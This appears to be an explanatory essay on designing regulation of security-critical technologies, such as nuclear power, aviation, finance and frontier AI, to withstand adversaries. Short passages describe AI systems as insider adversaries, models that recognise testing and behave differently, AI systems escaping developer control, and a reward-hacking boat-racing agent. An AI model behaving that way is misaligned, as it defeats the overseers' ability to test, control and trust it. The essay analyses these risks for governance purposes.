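# Designing regulation of security-critical technologies to withstand determined adversaries

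## What a regulatory regime is, and what changes when someone tries to defeat it

A regulatory regime consists of the rules on a technology and the bodies that write, check and enforce them. Aviation, medicines, dams and nuclear power stations all have one. Most of the work in these regimes goes into preventing accidents. Parts wear out and pilots misread instruments, and the regulator tries to keep such ordinary errors from adding up to a disaster. For some technologies, the regime must also deal with people who may want to steal them, sabotage them or use them to attack others, and with firms and states that may want to escape the rules for profit or advantage. An adversary here is anyone who studies the rules or defences and changes behaviour in order to defeat them. Evasion means defeating a rule's purpose, whether the adversary breaks the rule or follows its wording.

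Many security-critical technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate civilian uses and seriously harmful ones. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel could also enrich it for a bomb, and an AI model that finds software flaws can help engineers fix them or attackers exploit them. A ban would be the simplest response, but it would also block the legitimate uses. A regime for a dual-use technology therefore has to allow ordinary users access and stop the rare user who intends harm, even though both often ask for the same thing.

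### Which technologies are security-critical

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, coined the term "security-critical" for sectors that pose extreme risks to national security. A sector meets his criterion if its worst case would kill thousands of people or more within months. He applies the term to civilian nuclear power, aviation, dual-use research in the life sciences and the development of frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time. He reasons that if the four sectors are similarly dangerous, the older three can supply templates for regulating AI, and he uses them to design a scheme for reporting AI incidents.

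The evidence for the four sectors is uneven. For nuclear power, Ortega cites a 1975 US study whose upper bound was 3,000 deaths soon after an accident and 60,000 later deaths from cancer. The Chernobyl accident, by his count, killed 2 workers within hours and 22 more in the following month, with perhaps 4,000 cancer deaths to follow. For the life sciences, he cites an estimate of tens of millions of deaths if a potential pandemic pathogen escaped from a laboratory, while the Soviet anthrax leak of 1979 killed 68 people. Both sectors therefore qualify mainly on modelled worst cases. In aviation, the collision of two airliners at Tenerife in 1977 killed 583 people, well short of thousands. Aviation meets the criterion because of the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which hijackers killed around 3,000 people by deliberately crashing aircraft that were working normally.

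AI had no such record in March 2025, when Ortega wrote that deployed systems did not yet appear to pose much danger. He relied on expert warnings about help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and systems that escape human control. His judgement of the danger quickly became outdated. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* describes how the AI company Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model from wide release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders that points to incidents in which AI systems outside their developers' control attacked European computer systems. Nobody has attributed thousands of deaths to any of this, so AI's place on the list still rests on a forecast, but AI systems are now much closer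 to what was forecast.

Ortega counts deaths from any cause, including accidents. A slightly different definition works better for designing rules against adversaries. It defines a security-critical technology as one whose theft, sabotage or misuse could kill thousands of people or gravely damage national security. The national security criterion matters particularly for AI. A thief can take a frontier model by copying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The theft might kill nobody and still give a hostile state a capability it could not have built.

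Cryptography and finance are not on Ortega's list, and judged by deaths they shouldn't be. They matter here because their practitioners have long dealt with intelligent opponents. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key, and they invite one another to break a cipher before anyone relies on it. Financial regulators face firms whose lawyers search every new rule for gaps, and they have made banks gatekeepers that must by law check their customers and refuse or report suspicious ones. Nuclear and aviation regulators have less experience with either kind of opponent.

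### The four elements of a regime

The most useful account of the parts of a security regime is *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND. It compares US regimes that require or induce private organisations to protect dangerous sites or sensitive data, in industries that include nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. These regimes were set up because the bodies behind them thought the market would not produce enough security by itself. A chemical company suffers only part of the harm if its plant is sabotaged, and more than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. Electricity utilities are interdependent, so one careless utility can bring down its neighbours.

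Mitch and colleagues found four elements in every regime, in varying strength:

| Element | What it supplies | Common forms |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and institutional capacity | Legal authority, money, expertise and staff | Government-led, industry-led, or a mixture |
| Security requirements | The standard that firms must meet | Prescribed measures, required outcomes, or measures scaled to risk |
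| Compliance verification | Knowledge of whether firms meet it | Audits, self-certification, reports with spot checks, continuous monitoring |
| Enforcement mechanisms | A reason to comply | Penalties, loss of a benefit such as a contract, public disclosure |

Requirements vary the most. Contractors who handle classified information follow detailed procedures. Chemical facilities had to meet 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft and controlling access, but could choose how to meet them. Detailed rules leave less room for interpretation and are easier to check. Standards that specify only the outcome suit an industry whose sites differ, but they rely more on the inspector's judgement.

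Where one element was weak, Mitch and colleagues found more gaps in compliance, and their examples are mostly mundane. The body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid had no power to enforce them for years, and some companies did not fully follow them until Congress gave it the power to impose penalties in 2005. The programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies could not keep up with applications, so some agencies used uncertified services. The office that protects US health records lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while breaches and complaints rose. Officials did not review the cybersecurity guidance for chemical facilities for more than a decade, and the responsible agency can no longer enforce the chemical programme at all because its legal authority expired in 2023.

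The payment-card case also shows that firms can comply with rules without being secure. Merchants must pass scans of their networks, but independent testers found that some scanning tools missed known vulnerabilities, so firms held valid certificates while their systems were open to attack. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge in their comparison that there is too little public data on how well the regulated organisations resist attack to say which approach yields the best security. Their four elements are good evidence about what makes firms follow rules, but not about whether those rules stop an adversary.

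### AI rules in force in December 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training content, and those with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), enforcement began on 2 August 2026, but the separate rules for high-risk systems wait until December 2027 and August 2028. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and, according to Just Security, requires frontier developers to disclose capabilities and report on their mitigations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to publish risk-management documents and report safety incidents (Davis Polk, 2026). Registration is already open, and Chip Dispatch's *New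 York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports a 72-hour limit for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations; an Illinois law, SB 315, follows in 2027. At federal level, export controls on advanced chips are binding and in force, but model testing is voluntary under the executive order described in Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Congress has enacted neither a general frontier-AI statute nor a federal override of state law, known as pre-emption. A bipartisan House draft proposed a three-year override in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) treats a federal standard as a possibility for the next Congress.

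Of RAND's four elements, enforcement is the one these laws cover most strongly on paper, at least in Europe. The EU can demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin. Capacity lags behind enforcement powers. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

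Commentators disagree about the requirements themselves. Just Security objects that neither the EU Act nor the guidance on complying with it specifies how far a company must reduce a risk, and that the California and New York laws give regulators no power to halt a deployment. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues instead that compulsory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a fair argument against prescribing measures too early, but it does not address verification, and a duty to disclose does little unless somebody can tell whether the disclosure is true. The open letter in Uuk's newsletter objects that Europe's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves.

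### Safety and security

Engineers use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against people. A small calculation brings out the difference. Suppose that a reactor has three shutdown channels, each a separate set of sensors and circuits that can stop the reactor alone, and that each fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

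$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}.$$

That reassurance depends almost entirely on the channels being independent. Suppose they all run the same software, and a rare combination of readings that occurs once in 100,000 uses freezes it. All three channels would then fail together about once in 100,000 uses, ten thousand times the rate first calculated. Safety engineers call this common-cause failure, and they build channels to different designs to guard against it.

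Even so, the combination rarely occurs by accident. An attacker who knows of the flaw and can feed false readings to the sensors produces it on purpose, and all three channels fail at once. The risk then depends on how likely an attacker is to have found the flaw. If one attacker in a hundred has, an attempted attack succeeds at least one time in a hundred, which is ten million times the original figure. A fourth channel with the same software would lower the chance of accidental failure from independent faults to one in a trillion, but it would not change the attacker's odds. A channel with different software would help, because the attacker would have to find a second flaw.

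Attackers also choose their moment, and can wait for a night when one channel is down for repair. They make past experience less useful too. An engineer can learn a good deal about how often a valve sticks from ten thousand quiet hours, but much less about next year's attack from ten quiet years, because the target may have become more valuable or the attacker may have spent those years preparing. Many precautions protect against both accidents and attacks. A containment building, for example, holds in radiation whoever caused the release. In other cases the two aims conflict, as when a fire door has to open easily from the inside but a guard would like it locked.

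The same reasoning applies to a regime as a whole. Suppose that a developer's own account of its model determines which duties apply, serves as the evidence the regulator reviews, and determines which events count as reportable incidents. A developer willing to give one false account defeats all three checks, just as one software flaw defeats three shutdown channels. Independent checks have to draw on something other than the developer's word. The EU has the legal basis for some of these. Its officials can test a model directly, and the European Commission has opened a secure channel for employees to report violations. How much protection these give depends on whether 36 people can do the testing and whether employees come forward.

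### What it means to withstand an adversary

No regime stops every attempt to evade it, so how well a regime withstands adversaries is a matter of degree. It depends mostly on how much money, time, skill and access an adversary needs to evade the regime, how likely someone is to detect the evasion and how soon, and how much harm follows when it succeeds.

How far detection limits harm depends on the technology. Suppose an insider, an adversary with authorised access, removes one kilogram of nuclear material just before each monthly check, and each check has a 20 percent chance of exposing the theft. On average the thief takes five kilograms before discovery, and about one such thief in nine gets through ten checks. If the chance rises to 50 percent, the average falls to two kilograms and only about one thief in a thousand gets through ten checks. Better detection directly reduces the harm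 in this case because the harm builds up slowly and inspectors may still recover the material. With model weights, a single copy is the whole loss, and once someone has released weights publicly, as Just Security notes, nobody can withdraw them. Discovering the theft the next morning helps to catch the thief but does little to limit what the thief can do with the model. Protection for weights therefore has to come mostly from making them expensive and difficult to steal, and from detecting the copying while it is still under way.

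The three measures leave out the burden on honest users, so a regime could score perfectly on all of them by closing the industry down. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict security standards can shut smaller companies out of the market and slow even the rich ones. Any gain in resistance has to justify these burdens.

All three measures also vary with the adversary. A system administrator may need only an afternoon to reach a file that would take an outside thief months, and an intelligence service can spend more on a single theft than any criminal gang would risk. A regulator therefore has to decide which adversaries a regime must withstand before assessing whether it will.

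## Specifying the adversary

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, sets out in writing the attacker that a licensed facility must be able to defeat. Owners plan their fences, alarms and guard forces around this description, called the design basis threat. According to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, to "defeat" attackers means to keep them from destroying or disabling vital equipment. Guards do not have to overpower the attackers, because requiring that might push private guards into offensive tactics that they cannot legally use.

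### What the rule specifies

The public part of the description has been in US regulations since 1979, in section 73.1 (*Purpose and scope*) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In the July 2026 text, the attackers have military skills, are willing to kill or die, and know which equipment to hit. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents, and they can arrive by land or water. They may come as one group through one entrance, as several groups through several entrances, or as scattered individuals, and a site has to be ready for each. Insiders also help them, passively by supplying information or actively by opening doors, disabling alarms or joining the violence. The rule also includes an internal threat, a bomb in a land vehicle, a bomb in a boat, and a cyberattack.

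The regulation sets out two threats, one for sabotage that releases radiation and one for theft or diversion of material that could go into a bomb. The public wording is almost identical for both, but the threats apply to different sites. Power plants have to defend against only the sabotage threat, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. Two fuel facilities, in Virginia and Tennessee, have to defend against both because they process enough weapons-usable material.

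Guards can stop thieves on the way in or on the way out, but saboteurs who expect to die only have to reach the right equipment. The risk of theft also depends on the material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that gave section 73.1 most of its present wording, concludes that spent fuel is too bulky, hot and radioactive to be an attractive target for thieves. The commission also relaxed some anti-theft requirements for test fuel containing plutonium at the Catawba plant, because each assembly was over 12 feet long, weighed about 1,500 pounds and contained less than 6 percent plutonium.

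The number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bombs are secret. They appear in separate documents open only to people with clearance and a need to know. The NRC can revise these documents without a new rulemaking if the changes stay within the public wording. The NRC has explained that it chose the number after its staff analysed the size of the groups in hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few very large ones. GAO found that the result fell within the range of most known terrorist cells. Some members of the public wanted at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September 2001. The NRC disagreed, noting that one official US account treated that day as four separate hijackings.

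### Where the operator's duty ends

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its security requirements on the largest attacker that a private guard force "can reasonably be expected to defend" against. This excludes attacks from the air, because shooting down an airliner takes military weapons. About 820 of the 919 public comments on the 2007 rule asked for barriers such as "beamhenges", rings of steel beams and cables meant to stop an aircraft before it hit the plant. The NRC refused and left active defence to the military and the aviation authorities. It did order each plant to have a way to keep its reactor core and spent fuel cool after fire or explosions have wrecked large areas of the site.

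A 1967 rule, written when people feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, excuses nuclear plants from defending against enemies of the United States. Industry groups argued that any stronger design basis threat would conflict with this rule. The NRC replied that the two limits are different, because the design basis threat describes what attackers can do, regardless of who sent them.

Several commenters wanted a clear line between the owner's duty and the government's. The NRC said a fixed line was neither possible nor desirable, and that guards would resist a stronger attack as well as they could until outside help arrived. That approach makes sense during an attack, when guards should act without first settling whose duty it is, but it works less well for planning. The NRC names the agencies responsible for air defence, but says only that many agencies share responsibility for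 heavier weapons on the ground. An owner can therefore leave a weapon out of its plans because private guards could not handle it, even though no agency has planned for it either.

### Kinds of adversary

Section 73.1 covers outsiders and insiders. A regime for a dual-use technology may face at least four other kinds of adversary, and each requires different defences.

| Adversary | Main advantage | Defences that address it |
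|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Chooses the time and place | Barriers, alarms, guards, network security |
| Insider | Authorised access and inside knowledge | Vetting, two-person rules, divided access, activity logs |
| Regulated firm | Produces much of the evidence the regulator sees | Independent inspection, protected whistleblowers, penalties |
| Customer | Looks like every other customer | Identity checks, limits on use, monitoring |
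| Foreign state | Money, patience and distance from domestic courts | Intelligence support, isolation of the most valuable assets, export controls |
| AI system under regulation | Already runs inside the developer's network, at high speed | Narrow permissions, separate monitoring, reliable shutdown |

The kinds of adversary overlap. For example, a foreign state can recruit an insider or buy through a front company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission classifies people by access rather than occupation. It counts a police officer or National Guard member working for the attackers as an outsider because such people cannot enter the protected area without an escort.

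Defences also fail when a regulator designs them for the wrong adversary. A large fine may deter a company, but it has no effect on an attacker who expects to die and very little on a foreign intelligence service. Background checks on staff do not help if management is falsifying the records.

The AI system itself, in the last row of the table, has no counterpart in nuclear power, because uranium cannot act to escape containment. An AI system can get around a restriction whether or not it has anything like an intention. Developers also give these systems access to files, code and networks so that they can do useful work, and this access puts the systems in much the same position as a human insider. The vetting used for human insiders works poorly on AI systems, because some models can recognise when someone is testing them and could behave differently.

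### The cockpit door

After the 2001 hijackings, aviation regulators required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors and keep them locked in flight. Designers gave cabin crew an emergency code that would open the door after a short delay, in case a pilot collapsed alone at the controls. Because a hijacker could force a flight attendant to reveal the code, the designers also let whoever was in the cockpit override it and keep the door shut.

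On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight left the cockpit. His co-pilot locked him out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The lock worked as its designers intended, letting the person inside overrule anyone trying to enter. This keeps out an adversary in the cabin, but it also lets an adversary who is flying the plane keep everyone else out. Letting people in the cabin overrule the cockpit would have allowed the captain back in, but it would also admit a hijacker who had the code, so no setting of the lock protects against both adversaries.

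Protection against the pilot has to come from something other than the cockpit door. Before the crash, US airlines already required a second crew member to enter the cockpit whenever one pilot left it. European regulators recommended the same rule within days of the crash, and later let airlines decide whether to follow it based on their own risk assessments. The rule also creates a risk, because it regularly puts another person behind the locked door.

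The cockpit door was a reasonable response to a real threat, and it has discouraged an unknown number of hijackings. But it also worsened an existing danger. Pilots could always crash their aircraft, and after 2001 a pilot alone in the cockpit could also lock out anyone who tried to intervene. A regulator who had listed both hijackers and pilots as adversaries at the start would have had reason to require a second person in the cockpit along with the door.

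### The case for naming an adversary

The argument for writing the adversary into the rule runs as follows:

1. Nobody can list every possible attack or afford to stop them all, so every defence has a limit.
2. The right defence depends on the attacker. A measure that stops one attacker may do nothing about another, or may help.
3. If the rule does not say which attackers to stop, each operator decides. Operators bear only part of the harm from a successful attack, so many will prepare for too weak an attacker.
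4. An inspector cannot judge whether a defence is adequate without knowing which attacker it has to stop.

It follows that the regulator should describe the attacker and hold operators to the description.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is weaker for a firm whose most valuable property is what thieves want, such as an AI developer with its model weights. Such a firm has good reason to guard that property, though its own losses from a theft would not include the harm the thief does to other people. The obvious alternative to the fourth is a checklist, but a checklist still depends on assumptions about the attacker. An inspector can confirm that a fence is eight feet high without thinking about attackers, but whoever chose that height had some attacker in mind. Unless that assumption was written down, nobody can tell when the fence has become too low.

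One objection to describing the adversary is that owners build defenses to match the description and no stronger. Even in force-on-force exercises, the mock attackers are not allowed to exceed its numbers and weapons. By 2006 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had approved harder exercises, but only for plants that volunteered. The NRC acknowledges that the design basis threat is not a worst case. Keeping the limit secret helps somewhat, because attackers who do not know it cannot plan an attack that just exceeds it. Measures that limit the damage help more. The ability to cool the core after losing a large part of the site gives a plant some protection whoever caused the loss, including attackers the description left out.

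A second objection is that cost influences how the regulator describes the adversary. The evidence comes mainly from GAO's review of how the NRC came to assume a stronger adversary in 2003. NRC staff sent a draft to the industry and asked what private guards could reasonably handle and what it would cost. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, replied that defending against one of the proposed weapons would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year. It put the cost of guarding against a violent insider at $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment and $5 million a year for staff. It also called the proposed vehicle bomb too large. The staff then reduced the bomb to the size the institute had suggested and dropped several of the weapons it opposed.

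Despite industry objections, the staff still kept the violent insider and one weapon that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s. The commissioners then removed that weapon and one other, and allowed plants that screened and monitored their employees to treat a violent insider as less likely. They gave no reason for removing the weapons in the document recording the decision. NRC officials told GAO that the staff's changes came from further analysis of intelligence, and GAO concluded only that the process created the appearance of industry influence. GAO recommended that a different office handle industry comments and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what a private force can reasonably face. Officials objected that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion.

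In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) denied that cost defined the threat, and agreed that it may not lawfully consider economic factors when deciding what protection is adequate. The denial is hard to reconcile with the earlier record, because the 2007 rule largely turned the 2003 orders into a general regulation. One commissioner had told GAO that he supported including a weapon because plants could afford to defend against it. The Energy Department, which guards its own comparable sites, worked from similar intelligence on the number of attackers but included weapons that the NRC left out. This suggests that intelligence alone did not settle the list, though it doesn't prove that the industry got its way. Some limit of affordability is probably unavoidable, but if the regulator states it openly, others can at least dispute it.

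The description also goes out of date. The NRC reviews the threat every six months, but its major revisions have followed attacks. It added the vehicle bomb after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and an intrusion at a nuclear plant the same year, and it increased the assumed number of attackers after 2001. The July 2026 text mentions land and water vehicles but not aircraft or drones. This is a reason to revise the description often more than a reason to omit it, since a rule that doesn't describe the attacker goes out of date just as fast, and readers can't tell from the text that it has.

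### The June 2026 proposal

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed in June to rewrite much of what plants must do to defend against attackers, while keeping the design basis threat as the standard for power reactors. A May 2025 executive order had required it to cut unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". Its chairman, Ho K. Nieh, argued in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026) that the existing rules reflected past threats and technologies. The agency expects savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, nearly all for industry.

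The proposal would remove the minimum of ten armed responders per site and let each owner work out how many it needs. An owner could rely on local police or other offsite forces, but would need the commission's prior approval to rely on them alone. Tactical drills would fall from four a year to two, and each guard would take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. The required standard of protection would change from "high assurance" to "reasonable assurance", though the NRC says it has treated the two as equivalent since 2016.

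The largest change is to what guards must prevent, which is currently significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, an owner could choose to prevent only a release of radiation above set dose limits. The owner would look for "achievable target sets", meaning equipment that the described attacker could destroy and whose loss would lead irreversibly to such a release. An owner who showed that there were none, even if no guards or operators intervened, would be exempt from most of the physical security rule.

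The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) published *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) the same day. In it, Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, says the proposed changes are simply meant to save owners money. He objects that guards would no longer have to prevent a release worse than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, and that police have other priorities and too little training to replace a dedicated force. But UCS welcomes tighter protection against theft of a more highly enriched fuel that many small reactor designs need.

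The NRC's partial answer is that plants that already comply could continue unchanged, and that it expects mainly new designs, with security built in, to use the alternatives. A reactor does not need ten guards if no attacker who fits the description could make it dangerous. But under the proposal, far more depends on that secret description. If the NRC dropped a weapon from the list, a target could cease to be "achievable" and a site could lose all its guards, so the influence that GAO worried about would matter more than it did in 2003. The NRC also limited the threat to what a private guard force can handle, and that limit makes little sense at a site without one. Public comments closed on 27 July 2026.

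### Naming the adversary for AI

The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of five security levels for model weights that RAND published in 2024. Each level is defined by a stronger attacker that a developer at that level can probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers the standard operations of the world's leading state hacking organisations, and level 5 covers their highest-priority operations.

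Like the design basis threat, the levels start from the attacker and work back to the defences, but they are public and address the theft of model weights rather than sabotage or misuse by customers. They do not specify which level a given developer should reach. By 2025, developers and regulators had begun to fill that gap. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended higher RAND levels for models with more dangerous capabilities, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models called for developers to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders.

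Foreign states are the difficult case. The NRC could leave the most powerful attackers to the armed forces because few of them would have reason to raid a power station in peacetime. Intelligence services have an obvious reason to steal a frontier model, and they can try without sending anyone across a border. If AI regulators followed the NRC and covered only the attackers a private company can handle alone, they would leave out perhaps the most important thief. Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to govern developers' security, and only the strictest, a compulsory regime under a new federal institute, explicitly aims to stop nation-states. Developers would submit security plans, and the government would inspect their security and try to break in. Regulators would have to demand less under a voluntary scheme, because firms could decline to join. Even under the compulsory regime, the government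 would probably need to share intelligence and help vet staff, which Mitch and colleagues propose as forms of voluntary cooperation.

Levels defined by type of attacker also shift as attackers get better tools. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November. Since September, the centre had seen many more attacks by people using AI agents, often with cheap open models and software written for testing defences. The agents work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and cost little to run. The attacks exploited familiar kinds of weakness, and ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of them. They were also easy to detect, though the centre warned that stealthier tools may follow. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will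 change the speed and scale of attacks more than the attackers' goals.

Cheaper attacks matter even when they are no cleverer. Suppose an attempt on one company takes $100,000 of skilled labour and succeeds one time in ten. A gang with $100,000 can try once, and has a 10 percent chance. If AI tools cut the cost to $10,000, the same gang can try ten companies. If the attempts are independent, its chance of getting into at least one is

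$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%.$$

The gang has the same money and no new technique, and none of the ten companies has weakened its defences. The description "criminal gang" would be the same before and after the tools got cheaper, so a regulator has to state what the attacker can do and how many attempts it can afford, and update both as prices fall.

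## Rules that can be obeyed in letter and defeated in purpose

Once a regulator has decided which adversaries to stop, it has to write rules that those adversaries will read. Some will break the rules and hide it. Others will practise avoidance, which means complying with a rule's words while defeating its purpose.

Drivers can violate a speed limit, avoid it, or honestly obey it when it doesn't suit the conditions. A driver who does 70 miles an hour where the limit is 55 violates it. A driver who keeps doing 70 by turning onto an unrestricted lane past a school avoids it. A driver who does 54 in thick fog honestly complies, but the limit is too high for the conditions. All three may be equally dangerous, but they call for different responses. Enforcement, such as patrols and fines, deals with violations, including Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests, which US law already banned.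 A lower limit in fog would probably be enough for the honest driver. A limit on the lane would work only until the avoider found another lane, so a regulator who amends a rule to stop avoidance should expect to amend it again.

### Why rules use proxies, and how proxies fail

Speed limits are meant to make people drive safely, but a rule to "drive safely" would be hard to follow consistently and harder to enforce. Legislators therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm they want to prevent. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, examines what happens when a proxy stops tracking its purpose. The term "misspecification" comes from AI research, where engineers have the same problem. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI rewarded an AI agent for scoring points in a boat-racing game, assuming it would do so by finishing the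 race. Instead, the agent scored more by driving in tight circles through the same power-ups and crashing into other boats.

Some proxies are too narrow. In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that followed an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a circuit. The missile complied with the treaty because an object is not in orbit until it has completed a circuit. It could also evade the main US early-warning system. In 1979, the two countries agreed to ban such missiles, but the treaty never came into force.

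Congress made a similar mistake without any adversary to exploit it. It expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes, and in 1992 it required their makers to pay royalties. The law's definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer drive, and the law was obsolete within six years. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the law did not cover the device because it copied music from a hard drive.

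A proxy can also fit well at first and then go out of date. In 1991, the US government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials raised the limit six times by the end of 2000, to 85 billion, more than 400 times the original figure. By then, buyers could link ordinary machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a limit on each machine achieved little. The government kept that measure until 2006.

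Proxies can also be too broad and prohibit harmless conduct. The main US computer crime law bans access to a computer "without authorization". Read literally, it criminalizes checking social media at work against company policy, and prosecutors brought several cases of this kind before the courts narrowed the law.

In most of these cases nobody set out to defeat the rule; engineers built faster computers and listeners preferred MP3s. The article is good evidence that proxies for new technologies go out of date quickly, but apart from the Soviet missile example, it gives less evidence of how well they work against people trying to defeat them.

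### Splitting a deposit

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, which gives investigators a trail when criminals bring cash into the financial system. A customer with $27,000 can deposit $9,000 on each of three days, and no single deposit triggers a report. Lowering the threshold to $8,000 would not help much, because the customer could make four deposits of $6,750.

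In 1986, Congress made the splitting itself an offence, now section 5324 of Title 31 of the US Code. Anyone who breaks up a transaction to evade the report is guilty, whatever the amounts, and prosecutors do not have to show that the money came from crime. Because the offence depends on the customer's purpose, splitting a transaction is no longer a safe way to avoid the report.

The ban on splitting deposits to avoid reporting also harms honest people whose deposits look like a criminal's. A grocer may bank $9,000 every few days only because his insurance covers no more than $10,000 of cash on the premises. Others split lawful money just to avoid paperwork, which is an offence even though it hides nothing harmful. In 1994, the Supreme Court considered the case of a gambler who had paid a casino debt with cheques bought from several banks, each below the limit. It ruled that prosecutors had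 to prove he knew that splitting was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement the same year. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of cases in which the tax agency had seized money over split deposits. Where the source of the money was clear, the owner had earned it legally in about nine in ten cases. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019 but kept the offence. A purpose test works best when officials first check for innocent explanations, and these figures suggest that they often did not.

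### Training compute

AI laws also rely on numerical thresholds. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, and so places the strictest duties on its developer. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$. Training compute is a useful proxy because developers can estimate it before training starts and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* accepts that some such measure is almost certainly necessary.

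The trouble is that developers keep getting more capability from each operation. The same article reports that the cost of training a simple image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021, through cheaper hardware and better methods together. Suppose that better methods alone halve the operations needed for a given capability every year. After 3.4 years, a capability that now takes $10^{26}$ operations would take

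$$10^{26}\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{3.4}\approx 9.5\times 10^{24},$$

which is below even the EU's threshold. Developers have other routes as well. They can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which passes on much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the compute. They can let a finished model reason for longer on each question, or give it tools and run many copies together. None of that running time counts as training.

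Most developers do these things to save money or improve their products, so most of this is honest compliance with a proxy that is becoming less reliable. A training run that stops at $9.9\times10^{24}$ operations, like a $9,900 deposit, may be avoidance or may have an innocent explanation. The EU has partly prepared for this by letting the European Commission place a model below the threshold in the strict category on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users, and change the threshold without new legislation. California counts later fine-tuning towards its total, and a state department must recommend updates every year, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

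### Chips just under the limit

A skilled firm can design its products around a rule that limits a proxy, as Nvidia did with US export controls on AI chips. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for advanced chips going to China. The limits covered processing performance and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this was legal, and BIS concluded that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

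A year later, BIS dropped the data-exchange limit and added one on performance density, which is processing power relative to chip area. *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, a summary by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, explains that the density limit was meant to stop buyers from simply using more, smaller chips. That tactic is the hardware equivalent of splitting deposits. Nvidia had another set of chips ready within weeks. According to Tom's Hardware, its H20 was 3.3 to 6.7 times slower than the H100 on AI workloads, but it had more memory (96 gigabytes against 80) and moved data in and out of that memory faster. The revised limits were a better proxy for a chip's usefulness in training language models than in running them, which often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) calculated that one of the new chips for China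 would run language models over 20 percent faster than the H100.

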